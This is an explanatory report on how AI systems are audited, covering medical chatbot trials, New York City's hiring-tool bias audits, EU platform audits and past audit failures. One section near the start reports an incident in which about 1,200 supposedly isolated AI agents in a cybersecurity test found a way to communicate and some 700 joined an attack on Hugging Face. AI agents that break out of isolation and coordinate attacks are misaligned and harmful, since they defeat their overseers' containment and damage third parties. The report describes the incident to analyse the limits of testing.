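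The clinicians' ratings did not correlate significantly with the patients'. An auditor who asked only one group could therefore miss either medical errors that patients did not recognize or points that confused patients but not clinicians.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Ferrera and colleagues, 2026) tested a medical chatbot called AMIE with 100 real patients before urgent-care appointments. The researchers concluded that using AMIE this way was feasible and safe enough to justify more research, and patients liked it. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients were better off. None of these newer studies repeats Bean and colleagues' comparison by testing current models both alone and with members of the public.

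### What a test of one agent would miss

Connections between AI systems are the hardest to test, and a failure in July 2026 shows how much they can matter. While OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of many AI agents, some of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to communicate. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

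An examiner who tested one agent alone might have learned what it could do and perhaps whether it tended to break rules, but not whether the barriers between agents would hold. Those barriers are part of the system around the agents and matter only when several agents are running.

METR also found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone, often because some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments that produced information for the others. An examiner who saw only one such agent might record a failed task and conclude that the agent was not very capable.

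Numbers matter as well. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one agent in 1,000 would find an unintended way to communicate. A test of a single agent would almost certainly miss this. But if 1,200 agents each had that chance independently, the probability that at least one would succeed is

1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 70%.

Once one agent succeeds, the others may not need to discover anything themselves, so a behaviour that is rare in one agent can become common in a group.

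Testing one agent is still useful. An examiner could send the agent a message that appears to come from another agent and see whether it joins in a forbidden plan. But to find out whether such a message could ever arrive, the examiner would have to run many agents together under realistic conditions, which costs more and needs secure containment.

Even METR's investigation covered only part of the system. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and looked mainly at one week in July. The investigation excluded earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI held the records, and METR had to return twice, once because the data it had received for its earlier reports was incomplete. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its experiments.

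### The organisation as the unit of audit

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test, so an audit of OpenAI's public products could have missed them. Brundage and colleagues had warned about this kind of omission six months earlier. They use the term "abstraction error" for a wrong conclusion that an auditor reaches by judging a whole system from a part or a simplified version of it. They describe four ways this can happen.

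| Form of abstraction error | Example |
|---|---|
| Portfolio blindness | The auditor examines a well-controlled public product, but the company's staff use a riskier model with wider permissions |
| Configuration drift | The auditor tests one set-up, and the company later adds a tool or loosens a filter |
| Non-compositional safety and security | Each component is safe, but the agent built from them can do harm |
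| Boundary mismatch | The service for customers is secure, but a thief could copy the model from the company's internal storage |

In each example, the auditor's finding about the part could be entirely correct, but it is a mistake to apply it to the whole company. The same mistake can also overstate risk, since a model with dangerous abilities may pose little risk inside a well-controlled system.

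Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors of frontier developers should treat the company as the most important unit to audit. They want auditors to examine its models and systems, computing hardware, and governance together. Hardware matters partly because a large unannounced training run will show up in the company's use of its computers. Auditors who examine governance can learn who wrote a document and what that person had to gain, which helps them decide how far to believe it.

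This argument is convincing for risks that arise inside a developer, such as model theft or unsafe internal use. But even an audit of the whole company doesn't cover what happens outside it. The developer of the hospital's language model may manage the model well and never learn that another firm's tool depends on its summaries, so an auditor has to examine the hospital to assess that risk.

Auditors with little time could also focus a company-wide audit on policies and interviews, which are easier to examine than thousands of running agents. The audit might then resemble a management system certificate, which doesn't show whether the product works. Brundage and colleagues do want auditors to test systems, and they accept narrower audits if the auditor relates the findings to the wider company.

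### What model tests are good for

Defenders of model tests reasonably reply that such tests are cheap, that anyone can repeat them on the next version, and that the results help everyone who builds on the model. If a developer checks once whether its model gives dangerous medical advice, thousands of hospitals and software companies don't each have to start from scratch.

For some risks, the model is the right level to test. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or someone steals them, other people can run the model without the developer's safeguards. It then matters a great deal what malicious users can do with the model itself. The third condition allows for this because it applies only to system-level risks.

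Model tests also help engineers find the cause of a problem, as component tests do in aviation. Rismani and colleagues cite work by Barocas and colleagues, who recommend testing the whole system to reveal harm and testing its components to explain it.

*MedRoundsQA* (2026) recommends that researchers test medical chatbots at scale in interactive sessions with simulated patients before they pay for studies with people. This is a sensible way to reject bad systems early, because a chatbot that can't help a cooperative simulated patient is probably not ready for real patients, who may be frightened.

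Simulated users are a weaker substitute for real people. Bean and colleagues repeated their trial with a language model playing each patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, well below the 94.9% that the models achieved alone but far above the result for real users. The simulation accounted for at most slightly over half of the drop between models alone and real users. It also did not usefully predict which scenarios real people would find hard to diagnose. Exam questions were no better as a guide. On some topics, models scored above 80% on the exam questions while the people using them scored below 20% in the trial.

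The cost of such trials can also be exaggerated. Paying the trial's 1,298 participants £2.25 each cost about £2,900. The doctors' and researchers' time must have cost much more, and a trial with real patients would cost more still. But a developer that spends millions on training a model could easily afford a study like this one before selling the model as a medical adviser.

### Why the third condition is hard to meet

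When the evidence belongs to several companies, the main obstacle to testing the whole system is the need for cooperation, rather than cost. The supplier of a general-purpose model knows how it trained the model, what changed in the latest version and perhaps how it has failed for other customers. The integrator, the organisation that builds the model into a product or service, knows what data goes in, what staff do with the answers and what happens to the patients. Each can test its own part, but neither can easily test the connection between them without the other's help. Davis and colleagues rarely found suppliers and integrators working together to trace a problem through the whole system.

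Large companies have this problem too. Davis and colleagues cite an audit of AI development at the drug company AstraZeneca, which relied on outside partners for some of its models and training data. This limited what the company and its auditors could examine. An aircraft manufacturer also buys parts from many suppliers, but it is responsible for the complete aircraft and can usually demand the evidence it needs. A hospital that buys access to a popular language model has much less bargaining power.

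A company that builds its service on another firm's model may not be able to rely on continued access. Belo, a financial technology firm in Argentina, lost its access to Anthropic's Claude without warning, which disrupted more than 60 accounts. According to Davis and colleagues, the firm's only recourse was an online form. An audit of Belo's service could have examined the effects of losing access to Claude, a risk that an audit of the model would not have identified.

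The law doesn't yet clearly divide the work between supplier and integrator. Davis and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act leaves unclear how much an integrator must modify a model before taking on new legal duties. Wider access is possible in medical device regulation, where the Medical Device Single Audit Program gives regulators full access to the systems under audit, even though device makers have trade secrets too. An AI auditor with similar rights could see both the supplier's and the integrator's evidence without either company having to show it to the other.

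The product may also change before the auditor has finished. A developer can update the model, its hidden instructions, its filters or the tools it can use, sometimes several times a month. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, and report that companies often update systems without letting outside assessors re-examine them. Research has the same problem. Bean and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2024 and published in February 2026, by which time newer models had replaced the ones they tested.

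Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds and withdraw it automatically when those conditions change. Auditors would examine matters that change slowly, such as governance, periodically, look again after a major release or incident, and monitor fast-changing settings continuously. For the hospital, this could mean rerunning a fixed set of patient records whenever a supplier changes its model. This check would take little effort, but it would not reveal that nurses had stopped reading the warnings.

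Nobody can list everything that people will do with a general-purpose chatbot. An airliner has a defined range of speeds, altitudes and loads, but Boeing still misjudged how 737 MAX pilots would respond. Bean and colleagues cite surveys in which one in six American adults consulted a chatbot about health at least monthly. Their ten scenarios cover common conditions, and they acknowledge that results might differ for rare ones.

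An auditor can make system-level testing manageable by judging one use at a time. For example, a hospital could ask for an audit of its prediction tool for adults in the emergency department, with the current language model and staffing. The auditor could test that arrangement properly and reach a clear conclusion. If the children's ward started using the tool the following month, the hospital would need another audit.

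## What happened when laws made AI audits compulsory?

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law to make companies hire independent auditors for commercial AI systems, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023. The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires much broader yearly audits of the largest online platforms, and the first reports appeared in late 2024. Both laws still let the company choose its auditor.

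### What New York requires

New York City's Local Law 144 forbids employers to use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotion in the city unless an independent auditor has audited the tool for bias within the past year. The details are in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). Employers must post a summary of the results on their websites and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. They do not have to offer candidates another way to apply.

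The rule's definition of an independent auditor begins almost exactly like the SEC's general standard. It disqualifies anyone who helped use, develop or distribute the tool, and anyone who, during the audit, works for the employer or the tool's vendor or has a direct or material indirect financial interest in either.

The definition omits most of the other safeguards in financial auditing. The employer selects and pays the auditor, may also buy consulting from them, and may rehire them every year without limit. The restrictions on jobs and investments apply only during the audit, so an auditor could join the vendor as soon as it ends.

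### How the impact ratio works

The auditor's main task is to compare how often the tool selects people from different groups. A group's selection rate is the number of its applicants who move forward, divided by the number who applied. The impact ratio compares this with the most successful group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose 600 people apply through the hiring tool. The auditor might find the following results, which use invented numbers and only two racial groups to keep the example short.

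| Group | Applied | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 200 | 80 | 40% | 1.00 |
| White women | 200 | 72 | 36% | 0.90 |
| Black men | 100 | 36 | 36% | 0.90 |
| Black women | 100 | 28 | 28% | 0.70 |

If the auditor compared applicants only by sex, women would have a ratio of 0.86 (33.3% against 38.7%). If the auditor compared them only by race, Black applicants would have a ratio of 0.84. Neither comparison would show how badly Black women do. One of the rule's strengths is that the city requires comparisons by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined.

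US regulators have long used a "four-fifths rule" for hiring, under which a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. This rule of thumb does not settle whether the employer broke the law. Local Law 144 has no threshold. One of the department's example audits, of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", includes a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. The city's law would let the employer keep using that tool, although doing so might break other laws against discrimination.

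New York's minimum requirement falls short of an audit in ISO's sense because, without a pass mark, the auditor has no requirement to judge the tool against. It is closer to an outsider's measurement, which the employer then publishes.

### What the ratio leaves untested

The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, but not age, disability or religion. It also does not test whether the tool picks people who would be good at the job, so a tool that chose applicants at random would get excellent impact ratios.

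For tools that score applicants rather than select them, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median, but employers may use a much higher cut-off. Suppose half of 1,000 men and half of 1,000 women score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 100 and 80 of them are men, the interview rates are 8% for men and 2% for women. The ratio of interview rates, which is what matters to applicants, is 0.25, but the employer can correctly publish an impact ratio of 1.

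The audit an employer posts may also contain very little information about that employer. The rule lets employers who use the same tool pool their data, provided each one that has used the tool contributes its own. In the earlier example of a website that scrambles two-column CVs, an audit of that employer's applicants might reveal the problem if it affected some groups more than others, but the effect could easily disappear in data that came mostly from other employers.

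New York prescribes the calculation precisely, but Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules leave auditors to decide how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

### How many employers posted an audit?

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for audits as a job-seeker might. In October and November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes per employer on company websites, LinkedIn and Indeed. Their search of 391 employers, with a follow-up survey, turned up 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted a report.

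Some of the 95% of employers may have complied with the law, because the rule covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it override other conclusions. Two employers could buy the same tool and only one would need an audit, depending on how much weight their recruiters gave to its scores. Each employer decides for itself whether its use of a tool is covered, and job applicants have no formal way to challenge that decision.

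Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether a missing audit is a breach. An employer might not use such a tool, might consider its tool exempt, or might have an audit it prefers not to publish. Of the 26 employers that answered the survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York, which is a legal way to avoid the audit.

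Most employers in the sample had hired Cornell graduates, so it may not represent restaurants or warehouses. The students also did not apply for jobs, so they would have missed any notice that an employer sent only to applicants. Even so, a law that relies on applicants to read audits has a problem if trained students can rarely find one.

The published results looked good, with only nine of the 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors told the researchers' colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below 0.8, and several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it. Before the study began, one employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8.

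Employers have a good reason to hide a bad result, because publishing it could cost them more than the penalty for withholding it. The maximum penalty of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help applicants or federal regulators bring a much more expensive case.

### What auditors said about their work

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other practitioners between July and December 2023 for *Auditing Work* (2024). They had invited 42 people, and some of the researchers had taken part in the public consultation on the rules, so the interviews are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

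The interviewees disagreed about what an independent auditor may do. Some thought an auditor could also advise its client, while others thought the two roles so incompatible that they refused to call themselves auditors. Many had audited companies with which they already had a relationship. Some companies did early audits in-house, on the grounds that another department was independent. That appears to contradict the final rule, which excludes anyone with an employment relationship with the employer.

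No law or professional body set out how the auditors should work. One organisation combined ISAE 3000, the accountants' assurance standard, with draft criteria from another interviewee's organisation. One auditor was particularly worried about the lack of guidance on sampling and said that "we could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results".

Getting data was often the hardest part of an audit. The city can regulate local employers, but the vendors that build the tools are mostly elsewhere and have no duty to cooperate. Some cited trade secrets or confidentiality agreements as reasons for not sharing data. Clients often lacked data too. One had no record of applicants' gender and assumed that half were women, although the rules do not allow estimated demographic data.

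Some interviewees saw benefits. One said the audit gave staff a shared document about the company's AI and made them feel entitled to a say in how the company used it. This is a reasonable benefit from a modest law, but it falls short of protecting applicants.

### What 116 audits contained

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every Local Law 144 audit they could find up to early November 2024. After hundreds of hours of searching, they had 116 audits in 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had an audit.

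In this larger collection, 53% of audits included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. That is a share of audits, whereas the nine in 386 that Wright and colleagues found is a share of ratios, so the two figures can't be compared directly. An audit that includes all the city's categories has 23 ratios. If each had a 2.3% chance (nine in 386) of being below 0.8, independently of the others, about 40% of such audits would still contain at least one. Small groups also produce low ratios by chance, so a single ratio below 0.8 is weak evidence of bias.

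Missing data is a more serious problem, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and *x* applicants did not state their group, then the group's true selection rate must be between

*s* / (*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*a* + *x*).

The lower limit is what results if all the unknown applicants belonged to this group and the tool rejected them, and the upper limit is what results if it selected them all. In the invented example, the tool selected 100 of 300 women. If another 60 applicants had left the question blank, the women's selection rate could be from 27.8% to 44.4%. With the men's rate fixed at 38.7%, the women's impact ratio could be from 0.72 to 1.15, compared with 0.86 in the published table.

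On this basis, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers accept that the unknown applicants would almost never all belong to one group. When they instead spread the unknown applicants in proportion to the known ones, the share fell to 28%. The second figure is more plausible, but it is still uncertain because people who decline to state their race may differ from those who do.

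Some audits had little to do with real hiring. The rule permits invented "test data" when an employer lacks enough real data, and 16% of the reports used it. In at least one case, the auditor gave imaginary applicants random scores, which will produce similar results for every group whatever the tool does.

More than half of the audits also made the simple error of reporting a ratio above 1, which is impossible under the city's formula because the denominator is the highest rate. Auditors apparently disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. Some employers reported identical results for what seemed to be the same tool. They may have pooled their data, but a reader could not tell.

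One auditor issued pass or fail verdicts as well as numbers. It passed tools even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it had failed one. Employers may have withheld failed audits, so the lack of published failures does not prove that the auditor was lenient, but an applicant could still learn very little from a pass.

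### Did the city enforce the law?

Enforcement was weak for the first two years. The department relied on complaints, but an applicant who does not know that software rejected them has no reason to complain. When Gerchick and colleagues published in 2025, they knew of no enforcement action under the law.

The New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, then audited the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI sells bias audits, so it would gain from stricter enforcement. In a report published in December 2025, DiNapoli called enforcement "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). He also criticised how the department handled complaints and found its reviews of employers inaccurate.

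The Comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches, where the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's compliance guide, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). According to a newsletter from the Comptroller's office, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had the most trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. These cases matter most because applicants have nothing to report when an employer posts no disclosure or audit.

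The prospects for enforcement had improved by late 2026. Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, now runs the department. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (October 2026) reports that his AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale warns clients that the department has a bigger budget, more staff and a new research division, and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. But the department has other priorities competing with hiring, including personalised prices and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* also orders a study of how automated hiring tools affect employees.

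More inspections would probably lead employers to post more audits, but the impact ratio would still measure the same thing, and a low ratio would still not breach this law.

### Europe's audits of very large platforms

The Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, TikTok and Google Search. Article 37 requires each to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the service meets all the Act's duties for such companies, including handling complaints and assessing risks to elections, children and public health.

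These duties include rules on recommender systems, the algorithms that decide which posts or videos a user sees. A platform must explain the main factors behind its recommendations and offer at least one version that does not rely on profiling users. It must also consider how its recommender contributes to wider risks, and reduce those risks.

The limits on auditors are much closer to financial regulation than New York's are:

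- The fee may not depend on the audit's result.
- The auditor may not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards.
- The same organisation may not audit a platform under the Act for more than ten consecutive years.

The auditor must also have proven expertise, and the platform must give it access to relevant data and premises. Auditors in New York lack that right and can spend months arguing with a vendor. The platform also built or controls most of what the auditor examines, so the evidence is less likely to belong to a company with no duty to help.

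Yet the platform still chooses and pays its auditor, and an auditor can keep a profitable client for ten years. The ban on other services covers only those related to the audit. The accounting firm EY wrote first-round reports on Meta's Facebook and Instagram and on several Google services. EY is also the financial auditor of Meta and of Google's parent, Alphabet. The Act permits this, but EY could lose much more than the fee for one audit if it fell out with either client.

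### How a platform auditor reaches a conclusion

*Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) explains that the auditor must reach "a reasonable level of assurance" when assessing compliance, the higher of the two levels accountants use. KPMG called its first report on TikTok an "independent practitioner's assurance report", a term accountants use under ISAE 3000.

The European Commission set out the audit method in a delegated regulation, which fills in the details of the Act. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) describes the draft, which required auditors to analyse three risks. Inherent risk is the chance that a platform would break a rule if it had no controls. Control risk is the chance that its controls fail to prevent or catch the breach, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses it too. The final regulation kept all three.

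Financial auditors often multiply these risks to decide how much testing to do. Suppose an auditor puts the inherent risk of a breach at 50% and the control risk at 40%. To keep the overall chance of an undetected breach to 5%, the auditor can accept a detection risk of 25%, because 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.05. If the platform's controls were useless, control risk would be 100%, and the auditor would have to test more to reduce detection risk to 10%. For a new kind of duty, estimates of inherent and control risk are largely guesswork, but the method at least directs most of the work to where a breach is most likely.

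The audit report must end in an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Under the text reproduced in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), any opinion other than "positive" must come with recommendations and a timetable. If the auditor cannot reach a conclusion on some point, the report must explain why. The platform then has a month to explain how it will carry out the recommendations, or to justify not doing so and say what it will do instead. New York's law has no equivalent step.

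### Where platform auditors have to invent the standard

Some of the Act's duties are easy to audit. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), a study of first-round reports on platforms that include Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, considers the duty to offer recommendations without profiling. An auditor can open the app, look for the option and test whether it works, so two competent auditors should reach the same answer.

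The duties on wider risks are harder to audit. A platform's measures must be "reasonable, proportionate and effective", but the Act does not state how much harmful material a recommender may promote before its safeguards count as ineffective. The delegated regulation covers how the auditor should organise the work but does not define a good enough result. These duties would probably fail ICAEW's test for suitable criteria, so the auditor has to decide what they mean before judging whether the platform has met them.

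Collecting the evidence is also difficult. *Doing Audits Right* (2025) focuses on how auditors should sample content and decide whether it is legal. If one post in 1,000 is illegal, a random sample of 3,000 posts would contain about three illegal ones, far too few to show whether the platform removes such posts reliably. An auditor who instead sampled posts that users had reported would miss the illegal posts that nobody reported. Someone also has to decide which posts are illegal, and this can differ between EU countries.

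Both "positive" and "negative" opinions on these duties therefore depend heavily on the auditor's own thresholds and samples. A demanding auditor may fail a platform that a lenient one would have passed, so readers have to compare the auditors' methods before comparing their opinions on two platforms.

### A clear number or a broad judgement?

| Condition | Local Law 144 | Digital Services Act, Article 37 |
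|---|---|---|
| Independence | Weak: bans jobs with and stakes in the auditee, but not other services or long tenure | Better: limits fees, related services and tenure, and gives a right of access, but the platform chooses and pays |
| A standard | Half met: a fixed calculation, but no pass mark and no rules on how the auditor works | Partly met: legal duties and a binding method, but vague criteria for the gravest risks |
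| System-level testing | Mostly unmet: usually real applicants, but often pooled and only at the tool's stage of hiring | Possible: the audit covers the whole service, but the auditor's choice of tests decides how much evidence comes from that level |

The European law is the better model for a serious audit, mainly because the auditor can demand evidence and the platform has to respond to the findings. But its audits are far more expensive. A company with 45 million users can afford a large accounting firm, but a small employer that buys one hiring tool probably cannot. A narrow audit makes sense for such an employer, provided the vendor has to supply the data and nobody describes the result as proof that the tool is fair.

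New York's narrow approach also makes its audits easier to check. Because the city prescribed a formula and made employers publish the numbers, researchers could recalculate the results, find impossible ratios and estimate the effect of missing data. Outsiders have a much harder time checking an auditor's judgement that a platform has done enough to protect children, unless the report also includes the thresholds, samples and test results behind that judgement.

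## Are the three conditions necessary, and are they enough?

The three conditions would be a poor test if good work often failed them or bad audits often passed, and there are examples of both. Some of the most useful investigations of AI came from people who had no inside access and followed no standard. Qualified auditors approved the accounts of Enron and Wirecard, and others certified a French company that was filling breast implants with unapproved silicone.

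### What Gender Shades found

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested commercial programs from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ that guess from a photograph whether someone is male or female. Researchers normally tested such programs on photographs of mostly lighter-skinned people, and in one popular collection only 4.4% of the people were darker-skinned women. A program that misclassified 34.7% of those women and 0.8% of everyone else could still score almost 98% on that collection.

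The researchers therefore built their own collection from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. A dermatologist made the final decision on skin type. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the collection. The programs' error rates were as high as 34.7% for these women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, then checked whether publicity had made a difference. All three companies named in the first study released new versions within seven months, and their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named, had error rates of 31.37% and 22.50% for the same group. This suggests that naming the companies helped, although the named companies were not chosen at random. The follow-up also used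 the same portraits, so a company could have improved more on this test than in ordinary use.

*Gender Shades* would do badly on the three conditions. It followed no audit standard and tested only the classifier, not any product built on it. One of the two researchers, Timnit Gebru, worked for Microsoft. None of this undermines the main finding, because anyone with the portraits and access to the programs could repeat the test.

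The classifier was also the right thing to test for this fault. The portraits had steady lighting and little variation in pose, so the companies could not easily blame bad photographs. A good score would have been much weaker evidence that the programs worked well, because the test did not include photographs taken on a dark street or with a cheap camera.

### What outsiders can and cannot do

Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) report in *Outsider Oversight* that NIST, the US measurement agency, did not check for demographic differences in its regular tests of face recognition until after *Gender Shades*. It then found that some programs were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. NIST had a fixed procedure and no product to sell, but it had missed the problem because it had not tested for it. The engineering association IEEE later drew on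 *Gender Shades* for a standard on facial analysis, so in this case the investigation had to come before the standard.

But an audit without agreed criteria can leave a dispute unresolved. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. It found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled higher risk. Verma and colleagues describe this as evidence of systemic racial bias. The developer replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both calculations could be right because they measured different kinds of fairness, and no prior standard specified which kind the program had to meet.

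Outsiders can also face legal threats. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers who were studying its advertising system. Even so, independent researchers found that Facebook kept showing job and housing adverts in a discriminatory way after saying it would stop.

A 2022 settlement between Facebook's parent, Meta, and the US Department of Justice set up a process much closer to a formal audit, with much of what such researchers had lacked. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a report from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US civil liberties group, describes how an outside reviewer checks Meta's quarterly reports against agreed measures of how it delivers adverts. Meta proposed the reviewer, but the government could object and ask a court to choose someone else. The settlement also lists the information Meta must provide.

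### What insiders can and cannot do

ISO counts internal audits as audits, and there are good reasons for doing them. Bogen points out that employees can examine a product before the public knows it exists, see its technical details and try out remedies. Most outsiders can start only after release, when the product may already have hurt someone. Years before the crashes, a Boeing test pilot discovered how dangerous a false activation of MCAS could be.

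Bogen cites research showing that companies often fail to act on bad results from their own evaluations. Their lawyers may also discourage staff from writing such results down, in case a court or regulator later asks for them. Raji and colleagues cite reports that Facebook suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation. For these reasons, Brundage and colleagues do not accept an internal audit on its own as credible assurance, even if the audit team is separate from the product team.

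### Reporting a fault and vouching for its absence

Independence matters much more for favourable findings than for unfavourable ones. A company's own engineers are more believable than outsiders when they report that its product is dangerous, but a sceptical reader will want someone else's assessment if they report that it is safe. In Gujarat, roughly a third of the passing results at plants that chose their own auditors were false, but there was little reason to doubt the failing results.

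A similar difference explains why *Gender Shades* needed no standard. It only had to demonstrate the fault it reported, whereas someone who reports no serious faults is asking readers to believe that they looked in the right places, knew what would count as serious and would have reported any they found. Readers can't repeat a search that depended on confidential records, so they need other reasons to trust it.

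Defenders of the three conditions can therefore reply that investigations like *Gender Shades* are valuable evaluations, but that calling them audits implies an assurance they cannot give. This is largely right. Even if the three programs had done well on the portraits, IBM should not have been able to advertise that independent auditors had cleared its product. According to Raji and colleagues, the face recognition company Clearview AI made a similar claim when it said it was "100% accurate across all demographic groups" under a civil liberties group's test method. This did not address the legal complaints about how Clearview had collected people's faces.

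Researchers do not use the word "audit" consistently. *Gender Shades* lists "Algorithmic Audit" among its keywords, and its follow-up has "Auditing" in the title. Yet Inioluwa Deborah Raji, who co-wrote the follow-up, also co-wrote *Outsider Oversight*, which notes that people do not conventionally regard such work as auditing.

A strict definition of an audit could do harm if lawmakers gave access only to people whose work met it, because a journalist who cannot offer assurance may still be the person most likely to find the fault. Raji and colleagues want certification to be open to public interest groups, law firms and journalists, and they object to laws that reserve access for academics.

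Even for assurance, the requirement for a standard is slightly too strict, because it would rule out a hospital's audit of its X-ray tool against limits the hospital had agreed on with the auditor beforehand. The requirement for system-level tests is not too strict, because it still lets auditors use component tests for component risks.

### Enron

Enron, a Texas energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, had approved its accounts for 16 years. On paper, Andersen was an outside firm that followed recognised auditing standards and examined the accounts of the whole group.

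Andersen's independence was weak in substance. Enron paid it for consulting as well as auditing, and Andersen had taken over much of Enron's internal audit work. In February 2001, senior Andersen partners discussed whether to drop Enron. They worried about its accounting but noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and they kept it. Soon afterwards, Andersen removed an internal critic from the Enron work after Enron complained about him. Raji and colleagues write that the fees and the fear of losing Enron as a client are widely believed to have contributed to accounting that overstated profits by $1.5 billion.

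The accounting rules were also part of the problem. A company could keep certain partnerships out of its accounts if outsiders supplied at least 3% of the capital. Enron designed partnerships to meet this minimum, and at least one fell short. Some partnerships were supposed to cover losses on Enron's investments, but their main asset was Enron's own shares. When the shares and the investments fell together, the partnerships could not pay. An auditor who looked at each deal separately could easily have missed this risk, much as an engineer who tests each safeguard alone can miss a shared cause of failure.

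### Wirecard

Wirecard was a German payments company that joined the country's main share index in 2018. Its auditor, EY, had approved its accounts for about a decade. In June 2020 EY refused to sign the latest ones, because €1.9 billion that Wirecard claimed to hold in Asian bank accounts could not be found. The money probably never existed, and Wirecard collapsed within days.

EY was an outside firm working to established standards, and the obvious explanation for its failure is weak evidence rather than a lack of independence. The Financial Times reported that for three years EY had relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee, without confirming the balance directly with the Singapore bank that supposedly held the money. EY replied that even very thorough audits may fail to uncover a fraud in which several parties collude. That is true in general, but confirming a balance with the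 bank is among the most basic checks an auditor can make.

The Financial Times had been publishing doubts about Wirecard since 2015, without the access to the company that EY had as its auditor. In 2019 the German financial regulator responded by temporarily banning investors from betting against Wirecard's shares and filing a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists. People may have dismissed the newspaper's reporting partly because EY, a respected auditor, had signed the accounts. An audit that gives false assurance can therefore be worse than no audit. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it from taking on certain new audit clients for two years.

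### PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women. From 2001 it filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel it had declared. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, was the notified body that assessed PIP's quality system. TÜV visited eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced each visit beforehand. It never tested an implant or inspected PIP's business records, which could have shown that PIP was buying too little of the approved gel.

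French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported that the implants were rupturing unusually often. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, although they had to act on signs that a device might not comply. TÜV may therefore have followed a standard that did not require it to test the implants, even though testing them could have exposed the fraud. A French appeal court nevertheless found TÜV negligent in 2021.

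Davis and colleagues give two wordings of their testing condition, which would have led to different results here. Because the fault was in a component, the gel, the original wording would have required a chemical test. The later wording covers only system-level risks, so it would not have required one.

| Case | What held on paper | What failed in substance | What the three conditions leave out |
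|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | An outside auditor, recognised standards and accounts for the whole group | Independence, and scrutiny of how the partnerships depended on Enron's shares | Oversight of the auditor |
| Wirecard | An outside auditor and recognised standards | The auditor's evidence for the bank balances | Competence, and direct checks for forgery |
| PIP | An outside certifier and EU rules | Testing at the level of the fault | Surprise visits, and a duty to test the product |

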